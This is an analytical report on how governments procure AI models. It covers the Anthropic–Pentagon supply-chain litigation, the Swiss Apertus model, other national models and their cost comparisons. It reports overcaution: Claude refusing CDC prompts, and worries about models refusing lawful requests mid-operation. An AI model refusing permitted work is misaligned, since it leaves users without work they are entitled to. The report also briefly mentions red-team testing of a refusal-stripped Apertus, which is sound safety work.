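The court record contains one clear case of Claude refusing to do a government user's work. In 2025, the commercial model refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The published rulings do not describe these prompts, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and caution about that subject is reasonable in a model for the general public.

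Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC blamed Anthropic for malice or negligence, or that it disliked the solution the company helped find. The agency got its change because Anthropic also wanted the model to work, and Anthropic already made other versions for government users. A benefits agency whose assistant refuses to discuss domestic violence with applicants might get similar help, since few other customers would object to the correction.

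The Pentagon cited the same incident in court as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with government work. The refusals support that point, although they came from a model that Anthropic had not adapted for such work.

### A model "trapped in amber"

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas focused on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. Anthropic has disabled some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model to follow a constitution of broad principles. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk to national security.

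Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The two courts were mostly describing different moments in the same arrangement. If the Pentagon signs a three-year contract and replaces its model every nine months, it will use four versions. Between replacements, Anthropic can do nothing to the model. At each replacement, the Pentagon can test the new version and reject it, but then it must keep the old one, which falls further behind the newest models every month.

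A static model can also fail in the middle of an operation without Anthropic's intervention, because it may have learned during training to refuse certain requests. The majority seems to have had this in mind when it expressed concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's finding about acceptance tests partly addresses that concern, but her finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model does not. Testers using a few hundred prompts will probably find a common refusal, but not one that occurs only in circumstances they did not anticipate.

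The amber argument is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. Every company that trains models for the Pentagon shapes each new version, and Lin reports that the government conceded Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI says the Pentagon even agreed to let it keep full discretion over run-time safeguards. Anthropic could not control that layer in Claude Gov. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the oral argument in May. That description also applies to the models that would replace Claude.

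The majority therefore needed something specific to Anthropic, and it cited the company's refusal of the clause and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the contractor as Palantir. The D.C. Circuit said the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin gave it much less weight because Anthropic had taken no action and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the bans that he had no objection to the use.

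Both readings are reasonable. Anthropic's question could not have stopped the model, but it could have made a contractor's lawyers nervous during a military operation. A clearer contract would have reduced this risk by stating who interprets the restrictions, how quickly the supplier must raise an objection, and that work continues until the two sides settle it.

### Two statutes and two results

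Hegseth used two laws that both speak of "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passed in 2010 to protect military systems | Part of a 2018 law on federal purchases of technology |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
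| Notice to the supplier | Not part of the statute's own procedure | Required, but the agency may delay it in an emergency |
| Court | Lin's district court heard the challenge | Only the D.C. Circuit may review it |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Lin read the older law as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. She reasoned that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not behaving like a saboteur, and that the law's limits would be meaningless if officials could apply it to any supplier they found difficult to trust. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the newer law requires no bad motive. On its reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse some tasks is manipulating the model's operation so as to deny a function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's narrower definition.

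The two rulings are therefore compatible, because they cover different purchases. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. In November 2026 GSA's purchasing page still listed an offer from Anthropic to federal agencies, so a federal benefits agency could buy Claude even though the military could exclude it.

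The judges disagreed more sharply about the facts behind the designations. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited the president's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's ideology, Michael's complaints about its statements to the press, and the fact that Michael still wanted a deal the day after the designation. The D.C. Circuit's majority found no causal link between Anthropic's criticism and the designation. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion, in which the majority calls the core of the dispute "contractual".

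The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei's public statement was also his final refusal of the clause. The breadth of the February bans is better evidence of a wish to punish, because a buyer worried about how a model behaves in combat has no need to stop the housing finance agency from using it. But that evidence applies less to the designation that the D.C. Circuit reviewed, which covered only the Pentagon's supply chain.

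The courts also differed on whether the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic first. Lin thought a conversation could easily have cleared up the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access deployed models. The D.C. Circuit's majority considered any error harmless, because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, received Anthropic's response and refused in June to change its decision. Lin's view is the better guide for a buyer that wants to get its facts right, because a supplier's reply takes little time to read and the Pentagon gave up its main technical claim after Anthropic answered it.

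Lin also found that the Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but that Michael had written it while negotiating the contract. A purchasing officer who negotiated with the benefits agency's supplier and also judged the safety of the supplier's assistant would have the same conflict of interest.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have struck down the second designation as well. In the 2018 law, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. She concluded that it should have a similar meaning and cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not what she called "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether the exclusion also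 violated the First Amendment.

Bot Mutiny reports her warning that the company that replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise argues that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA is a trade group whose members have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over them.

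Henderson's reading would also help buyers in practice, because the majority's definition gives suppliers a reason to hide restrictions. That definition covers both open and secret restrictions, but officials can punish only the ones they know about. A supplier that fears a designation may write a permissive usage policy and say less about what it trains a model to refuse. Buyers need that information for their tests. The benefits agency would rather read in a supplier's documents that a model avoids legal questions than learn it from applicants' complaints.

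The majority had a reasonable point about motive. If a model refuses an urgent and lawful request, the user suffers the same harm whether the supplier acted openly or deceitfully. But an open restriction lets the buyer choose another model beforehand, which ordinary purchasing rules already allow. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

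The Pentagon replied that ordinary rules did not adequately address Anthropic as a subcontractor, since the Pentagon also received Claude inside other companies' products. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. The most practical argument for the designation is that a large buyer may not know where a model is in its supply chain, and a general exclusion lets it act without finding out first.

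### Who should decide on lawful uses

The Pentagon's best argument is that limits on the military should come from the elected president and Congress, not from Amodei, who does not answer to voters. Congress decides what the military may do, and courts can enforce the law. If every supplier added its own limits, two units on the same mission might follow different rules because they used different models. A limit can also be hard to interpret under pressure. If a model were helping to defend a base from an attack thirty seconds away, the crew could not wait for lawyers to decide whether letting it fire would count as lethal autonomous warfare, or ask Anthropic for an exception.

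Anthropic's best argument is about what its model can do. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. A lawful use can still exceed what a model can do safely, and its maker should say so when it does. If a model wrongly identifies one vehicle in 1,000 as a target and examines 20,000 vehicles, it will produce about 20 false targets. Officials can accept that risk, but they need to know the error rate to decide well.

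This argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability. But it also said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be correct, but it is a reason for Congress to change the law, and the objection would still apply to a model that made no mistakes. In his public statement, Amodei gave both kinds of reason, describing some uses as beyond what the technology could reliably do and warning that AI could sometimes undermine democratic values.

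A supplier can still refuse to sell on grounds of conscience. Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the government need not buy on terms it dislikes. What the government may do to a supplier that refuses is a harder question. The majority reads the 2018 law as letting officials do far more than buy from another supplier.

The two sides could have agreed on a test for the reliability claim. For example, the contract could have specified a maximum error rate for identifying targets, a set of secret test scenes and an independent tester. The restriction on autonomous weapons would have ended when a version of the model passed. If one version failed, the next could have been tested. This would have turned part of an argument about authority into a checkable specification, but it would not have settled the dispute about surveillance.

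### Hours to switch off, months to remove

The bans also give some evidence of how quickly agencies can leave a supplier. On 27 February, GSA told agencies it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its platform for trying models. The government's personnel office also blocked Claude. The Treasury announced its own ban on Monday, 2 March, and had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week. Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, four days after the president's order.

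A memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The deadline fell at the start of September, about six months after the president's order, whereas the Treasury had needed about one week.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the civilian agencies were mostly switching off access, which an administrator can do in minutes without finding a replacement. On 2 March, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This suggests that the department did not know what it would lose when it decided to disable Claude.

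The president announced a six-month phase-out in a post on 27 February, and the Pentagon's memorandum repeated almost the same period a week later, so officials may have taken the figure from the post rather than from a survey of their systems. The long period still suggests that they expected removal to disrupt their work. Anthropic pointed out in its lawsuit that the Pentagon had declared Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

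Contractors bore part of the cost. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude to keep their Pentagon contracts. One company switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. No agency's own estimate of the cost of switching suppliers includes these expenses, although contractors may later recover them through higher prices.

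### How much one dispute can establish

The case shows that a government can hold a commercial model in a form its supplier cannot reach, test every replacement and still depend on that supplier for the next version. One example is enough to prove that this is possible, however common such disputes are.

The case is much weaker evidence about how negotiations over AI usually end, because only the failed one reached the courts. Hegseth said that other suppliers had not raised Anthropic's concerns, and anyone who looked only at lawsuits would miss the contracts those suppliers signed. Anthropic was also unusual in being prepared to lose a large customer over its restrictions. It told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. A reseller that depends on one agency for half its income would probably behave differently.

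Neither side gave Lin test results for the two prohibited uses, autonomous targeting and mass surveillance, so her order cannot settle who was right about Claude's reliability in them. She found no occasion on which Anthropic had used its policy to stop a military operation, and the Pentagon's fear that it might do so remained a prediction.

The benefits agency could run acceptance tests like the Pentagon's on a small scale, but it could not make the same threats, because it has no power to designate anyone a security risk. For an ordinary buyer, the CDC's experience is probably more useful than the Pentagon's.

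### The request to the full court

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case, and that designation has remained in force since. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning by all the court's judges. The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November.

Appeals courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing by the full court, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects Anthropic's to succeed. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to do this, but they are little evidence of how often it declines. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, focuses on the wording of the law. He argues that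 the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own statements show it was worried about different threats.

The government has also appealed the preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon can still refuse Claude, but only through ordinary purchasing rules. If the September ruling stands, officials can exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's whole supply chain because it openly trains its models to refuse certain tasks, as all the large American developers do to some extent.

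## Publicly built models and the options between renting and building

A government that wants to decide what a model learns to refuse can train its own or pay a domestic developer to train one. Of the governments that have tried this, Switzerland has documented its attempt most fully. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, also accepts images and audio.

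### What the Swiss team decided for itself

The team chose all of the model's training data, which *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes as 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They used only openly available sources and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years. Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, says in the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that this removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

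The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI processor. It ran on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors at once on Alps, the supercomputer at CSCS. The Swiss AI Initiative, which includes Apertus, has a grant of 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 in addition to its computing time.

The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, the recipes for rebuilding the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds "open values" to this list, because the principles behind the model's behaviour are public too. Users who download Apertus 1.5 must still accept a usage policy.

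The Apertus team controlled the training data, so it could run a test that a buyer cannot. To find out whether the model would recite copyrighted text, the team inserted passages from old books into the data, some of them 128 times, and then tested whether the model could continue them word for word. It mostly could not, because the training method had skipped some words of every passage. The method failed for some famous texts that also appear on the web with different spacing, because it had skipped different words in each copy, so the model could learn the whole passage.

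### Writing values into the model

For subjects people disagree about, the team wrote a general behavioural specification, a charter of eleven articles that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Under Article 2, the model should say that an answer is unknown when the evidence is insufficient, which the benefits agency would welcome. Article 6 could cause the agency trouble, because in licensed fields such as law the model should offer background knowledge and not advice on a specific case, but an applicant who asks whether she qualifies wants advice on her case. The agency might have to override Article 6 in its system prompt.

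Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those who had an opinion, agreement with its articles averaged 97.3%. This shows that the text is uncontroversial, but few people would object to a charter that asks for clear and accurate answers. The survey did not ask residents to judge the model's replies to disputed questions.

To train these values into Apertus, the team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers from 1 to 9 against the charter. The training then favoured answers with higher scores. The team tested the scoring by having the same Qwen model spoil good answers step by step and checking that the scores fell. The test shows that Qwen gives lower scores to answers it has spoiled itself, but it does not show that Qwen interprets "neutrality" as a Swiss reader would.

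Apertus 1.5 relies on Qwen models as well. In the last stage of training for the smaller version, Apertus answers a question and a Qwen model suggests how the answer could follow the charter more closely. Training then moves Apertus towards the answer it would give with that advice. Xu and colleagues also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers. The resulting model followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but its mathematics performance was about 3% lower, so they kept Qwen. The Swiss team could reverse that choice, whereas a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has no say in who or what scores the answers during training.

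### Test scores and use in government

Apertus did much worse than foreign open-weight models of a similar size in the first team's own tests. Meta and Alibaba released the two models below in 2024.

| Test, % correct | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
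| Facts about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in several languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

The Swiss model was ahead only on the multilingual test, and both foreign models did better on knowledge of Switzerland. A public body that wants a model with local knowledge should therefore test for that knowledge rather than assume a local developer has supplied it. Apertus 1.5 improved on nearly every test. The larger version's score for using other software rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, close to Llama's 71.6%.

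The best-documented government user is the canton of Ticino, whose staff translate confidential papers between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton, which runs it in its own data centre. In the company's tests, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 90% to 94%, compared with 91.4% for a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned.

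Ticino's translation tool previously used a model from the French company Mistral. The canton switched to the Swiss model partly because the Swiss team had documented its training data. Switching was easy because the canton had the hardware and a contractor able to adapt either model. Most of the canton's control over the tool came from running and retraining the weights itself, which any open-weight model would have allowed.

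Other uses are more tentative. Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT firm ti&m that the Federal Supreme Court and the city of Zurich were running pilots. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Liip, the agency that tested Apertus for Zurich's question-answering service, had not yet used it in client projects. Liip found version 1.5 more likely to decline to answer when it lacked information, but still weak at basing every part of an answer on its sources, a weakness that a benefits agency could hardly accept. One wrong answer, about Zurich's population, arose partly because the search software had picked an old document, which would have happened with a rented model too.

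### Whether openness led to better checks

Access to the training process has helped the Swiss team find faults. The team released the larger Apertus 1.5 model in July without the final charter stage because that stage seemed to harm the model's mathematics. It later traced the problem to inconsistent settings in the software that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, the stage improved adherence to the charter by 2.4% and left most other abilities unchanged. A buyer could have measured the decline in mathematics but could not have found the cause. However, the team had made the mistake itself and did not discover it before the release.

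The team also gave outside testers copies of Apertus 1.5 from which it had removed the tendency to refuse, so that the testers could look for dangerous knowledge that refusals might hide. The team provides the review report on request but withholds its detailed test criteria because they could help criminals. This testing is a better check than most agencies could arrange with a closed model, although a supplier could offer the same access under a confidentiality agreement.

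Other checks did not depend on openness. Journalists asked Apertus to imagine a cleaner who has three children and loves to cook, and it invented a Puerto Rican woman named Maria Rodriguez. Anyone could have run the same test on a closed model such as ChatGPT. One of Apertus's developers told Swissinfo that the first version had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity (*Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*). In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the ethicist Ning Wang argues that transparency can expose choices about values but cannot settle them, and that institutions have to make use of it.

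The training-data summary that EU law requires developers to publish was less impressive than the technical record. AIAL, a research group, grades these summaries, and its *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the Swiss one a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The summary lost marks mainly because the team disclosed using web crawlers but didn't explain how. A small agency is more likely to read such a summary than to search trillions of tokens of training data.

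Public ownership has therefore led developers to make some better checks, but there is much less evidence that public users check the models' behaviour more thoroughly. Robodebt showed that a government can own a system outright and still ignore its faults. Ticino's main published evidence is its contractor's translation scores, which are similar to what a private supplier would provide.

### Four other national projects

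The Netherlands, Spain, South Korea and Singapore have each bought a different kind of control.

| Project | Public money | Starting point | Main gain in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | Trained from scratch | Permission for the training data |
| ALIA | Time on a €151 million shared supercomputer | Trained from scratch | More weight for Spain's languages |
| South Korea's competition | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Trained from scratch, as a condition | Rival developers and repeated reviews |
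| SEA-LION | S$70 million for the wider programme | Mostly foreign open weights | Regional languages and a choice of base model |

The Dutch research organisation TNO, the national forensic institute and SURF, which runs computers for universities, developed the language model GPT-NL. The project received its grant in 2023, began training in 2025 and expected its first users in 2026. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply articles for a share of the income. The developers can therefore say where the material came from and on what terms, which few suppliers can. This does not guarantee correct answers about Dutch benefits, so an agency would still need to check the model's answers using its own test households.

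The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA to specialise in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. For its related Salamandra models, it doubled the share of Spain's co-official languages in the training data and halved the share of English. A Basque benefits office could not get a commercial supplier to change its training data like this for one order.

Spain announced trials of ALIA at the tax agency and in primary care, but the model had a "rocky initial reception" in January 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. A version better trained to follow instructions came out that December. The state could order the change without a supplier's consent, but it still waited eleven months. Public ownership does not ensure equal quality either. In the first Apertus tests, the 7-billion-weight Salamandra averaged 19% on coding and mathematics, compared with 44%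 for the smaller Apertus model.

South Korea supports companies that compete to build AI models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, gave them processors and data, and said it would review them about every six months until two remained. Its target was at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. This reduces the problem that Williamson identified in long contracts, because the government still has rival suppliers after the first award. It can also withdraw support from a team, which is a much stronger threat than a benefits agency's threat to leave. But the companies keep most of the knowledge of how their models work, so the state has less control over the models than over the competition.

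The first review, in January 2026, eliminated two teams. One was Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, which had broken the requirement to train models from scratch by using an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Outsiders had compared the two sets of published weights and found them nearly identical. Another team, Upstage, was also accused of copying a Chinese model, but its accuser apologised after it showed its training records in public. These episodes are the clearest evidence that open weights and records lead to real checks, although the checks concerned the models' origin and not their answers. After the review, the government reopened one place to other firms.

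AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch and then began adapting foreign ones, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It can specify how a model handles Indonesian or Thai, test it with local speakers and switch to a better base model when one appears, but it cannot control how those companies trained the originals. One version builds on Apertus, whose training history is known. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that openness matters for research, but that avoiding some data affects performance.

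### What the owners still depend on

All five projects train on American-designed processors, mostly from Nvidia. A chip supplier has much less power over a model's behaviour than a model supplier does, because it does not decide what the model learns. Processors that are already installed also keep working after a dispute. But a state may be unable to buy enough processors to train its next model. In January 2025 the United States published a rule that would have limited Switzerland's purchases of advanced AI chips. The next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, says in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

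Public developers also lack the steady user feedback that a popular commercial chatbot provides. The Apertus team now gets voluntary feedback through Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Private contractors do much of the work of adapting Apertus for public bodies, and cloud companies including Amazon and Microsoft host it. An agency that uses Apertus through Microsoft's cloud has a publicly built model but depends on a foreign company to keep the service running.

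These dependencies are easier to replace than a closed model. Ticino could hire another contractor, and an agency could move the same Apertus weights from Microsoft to a Swiss data centre. But replacing the judge model would mean repeating part of the training, because its influence remains in the weights.

### The options in between

The simplest intermediate option is to run an open-weight model on state hardware, as Ticino does, so that applicants' details stay on site. France's digital directorate does this for many public bodies through Albert API, a shared service that runs several open-weight models. But someone has to install security patches and decide when a new version is better.

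A supplier can also place a closed model in a government enclave. This gives agencies a more capable model than open weights do, but they can only refuse a new version, not produce one, as the Pentagon found with Claude. Some arrangements share control further. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector. It would run in a cloud that an SAP subsidiary operates with Microsoft technology. German staff would run the computers, but OpenAI would still decide how to train the model.

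A framework agreement with a domestic company sets terms under which many public bodies can place orders. The French armed forces ministry announced one with Mistral in January 2026, under which the models would run on French infrastructure. A government may have more influence over a supplier of Mistral's size than over OpenAI, because its orders make up a larger share of the supplier's income. The government and the domestic supplier are also subject to the same courts. But Mistral has foreign investors and customers, and its owners could sell it. A careful buyer would require the company to deposit a copy of the weights with a third party, and would secure the right to use and modify them if the company failed or was sold.

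Putting several suppliers behind one interface, as GSA does with USAi, makes it cheaper to switch between them. If a common platform handled security approval and the connection to the case records, the benefits agency's switching cost would fall from $180,000 to $70,000. About 60 avoidable errors a year would then be enough to justify switching, down from 150. However, the agency would also come to depend on whoever runs the platform and decides which models to admit.

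### What each option would cost

If a country of 10 million people has 200,000 public employees, and each asks a model 20 questions every working day, they will make 880 million requests in a 220-day working year. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.9 cents, so the yearly bill would be $7.9 million.

To run an open-weight model itself, the country might need 400 GPUs, including spares at a second site. At an assumed full cost of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to $8.8 million a year.

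For training, the Swiss team estimates that a well-prepared group could repeat its larger run in about 90 days on 4,096 processors:

4,096 × 24 hours × 90 days = 8.8 million GPU-hours, or about $22 million.

Experiments, failed runs and later fine-tuning might double that to $44 million. A new model every two years would then cost $22 million a year.

| Yearly cost in $ million | Rent | Host | Build and host |
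|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 7.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Training | – | – | 22.1 |
| Buying and preparing data | – | – | 5.0 |
| Staff at $150,000 each | 3.0 (20 people) | 6.0 (40 people) | 21.0 (140 people) |
| Total | 10.9 | 14.8 | 56.9 |

The staff numbers, salaries and data budget are assumptions, and agents that work for hours would use far more tokens. Under these assumptions, controlling the weights costs about $4 million a year more than renting, and controlling the original training costs another $42 million. Heavier use would not recover that $42 million, because running the model costs slightly more per request than renting one.

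Even the country's whole yearly budget of $57 million would not pay for a model that competes with the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $57 million would cover about half a day of it.

Falling prices make renting and hosting more attractive. Epoch AI's "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Estimates depend heavily on the test, and earlier ones cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

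If prices fell 13-fold a year, the country's $7.9 million bill for the same capability would drop to about $600,000 after one year. If a national model took two years to plan and train, rivals would by then offer its target performance at 1/169 of the original price. Cheaper methods would help the national team too, but its researchers' salaries would not fall at the same rate.

Several states could share these costs. Joint renting would save little on fees, and it would bring limited influence because ten such countries would together spend $79 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's current spending on computing. Joint building would save much more, because ten countries could split the $42 million and pay about $4 million each. However, they would have to agree on the model's values, and a charter acceptable to ten governments might specify very little. One solution would be for each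 country to fine-tune the shared model to its own values.

Europe already buys supercomputers jointly, including the one that trained ALIA. But in 2021 the European Commission sued AstraZeneca over late deliveries of a Covid vaccine it had ordered jointly for all member states. The contract required only "best reasonable efforts", and the two sides disagreed about what that meant. GSA's clause on accurate answers uses almost the same words, so a group of states buying AI should specify an error rate.

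### How far open and public models lag behind

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are a few months behind the leading closed ones, according to an estimate Jaggi gave ti&m. Jaggi put fully open models like Apertus a few months further back. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even models small enough for a home computer trailed the leaders by a year or less.

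Jaggi's estimate for fully open models looks optimistic for Apertus. An engineer at Artificialy told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. On the test of how well models use other software, the larger Apertus 1.5 still scored slightly below a Llama model that was 19 months older. In May 2026 Schlag expected Apertus 2.0, the next major version, later that year, but it is now officially planned for 2027. Schlag has said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS, 2026).

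A delay matters less for a job whose difficulty stays the same. If a model released in 2025 can explain the housing allowance reliably, the benefits agency loses little by using it in 2027. The delay matters much more if the agency wants an agent that checks payslips, opens case files and drafts decisions, because leading models are improving quickly at such work.

| | Renting | Hosting open weights | Building |
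|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | System prompt and contract terms | Also fine-tuning | Also the training data and original values |
| Verify | Tests of answers, with limited access to records | Also tests of the weights | Also the whole training record |
| Change | Configuration, and the supplier's help with the rest | Retraining, freezing and restoring versions | Everything, within the team's skill and budget |
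| Continuity | The supplier can retire a model or stop serving it | The agency keeps its copy | The state keeps its copy and the means to replace it |
| Capability | The best available | A few months behind | Perhaps one to two years behind |
| Yearly cost in the example | $11 million | $15 million | $57 million |

### Whether a state should build

Schlag argues that whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals, and that outsourcing AI gives this power to foreign developers. A state that only adapts foreign models also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped, the state could keep its old copies but would have no better version to adopt, and perhaps nobody who knew how to train one. It might also inherit a hidden fault that its testers would not think to look for. A public team keeps training skills in the country and knows what went into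 the model.

A government can get most of this control for less money. Ticino improved its translations by fine-tuning a small model, and Perplexity removed political censorship from a DeepSeek model. A state worried about losing access to new weights could keep copies of several models and employ people who can retrain them. A home-built model is still open to foreign influence if a Qwen model judges its answers. The risk of hidden faults is harder to address and justifies a publicly trained model for some defence work, but that risk alone would hardly justify another $42 million a year for translation or housing advice.

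The argument for buying is that this money could do more good paying for 280 people to write specifications, test models and manage contracts. The British government's central team for its largest digital suppliers has 15 people. The 280 specialists could compare the best models from several companies every few months and move agencies to whichever worked best, while a national laboratory would be under pressure to defend its own product.

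But judging by the small size of Britain's team, a government that saves money by renting may not spend it on testers. Testers also cannot repair a closed model or stop a foreign government from interfering with the service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Whatever the cause, a ministry that handles benefit payments has to plan for losing its supplier at short notice.

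Hosting removes much of that objection at little extra cost, so it is the best starting point for most countries. Training from scratch makes more sense where the state already has a suitable supercomputer, or where commercial developers neglect its languages, as with Romansh or Basque. The benefits agency could rent a leading model for difficult questions and keep a tested open-weight model on government hardware for ordinary ones. If the rented service stopped, the agency could switch to its own model the same day and send the difficult questions to caseworkers.
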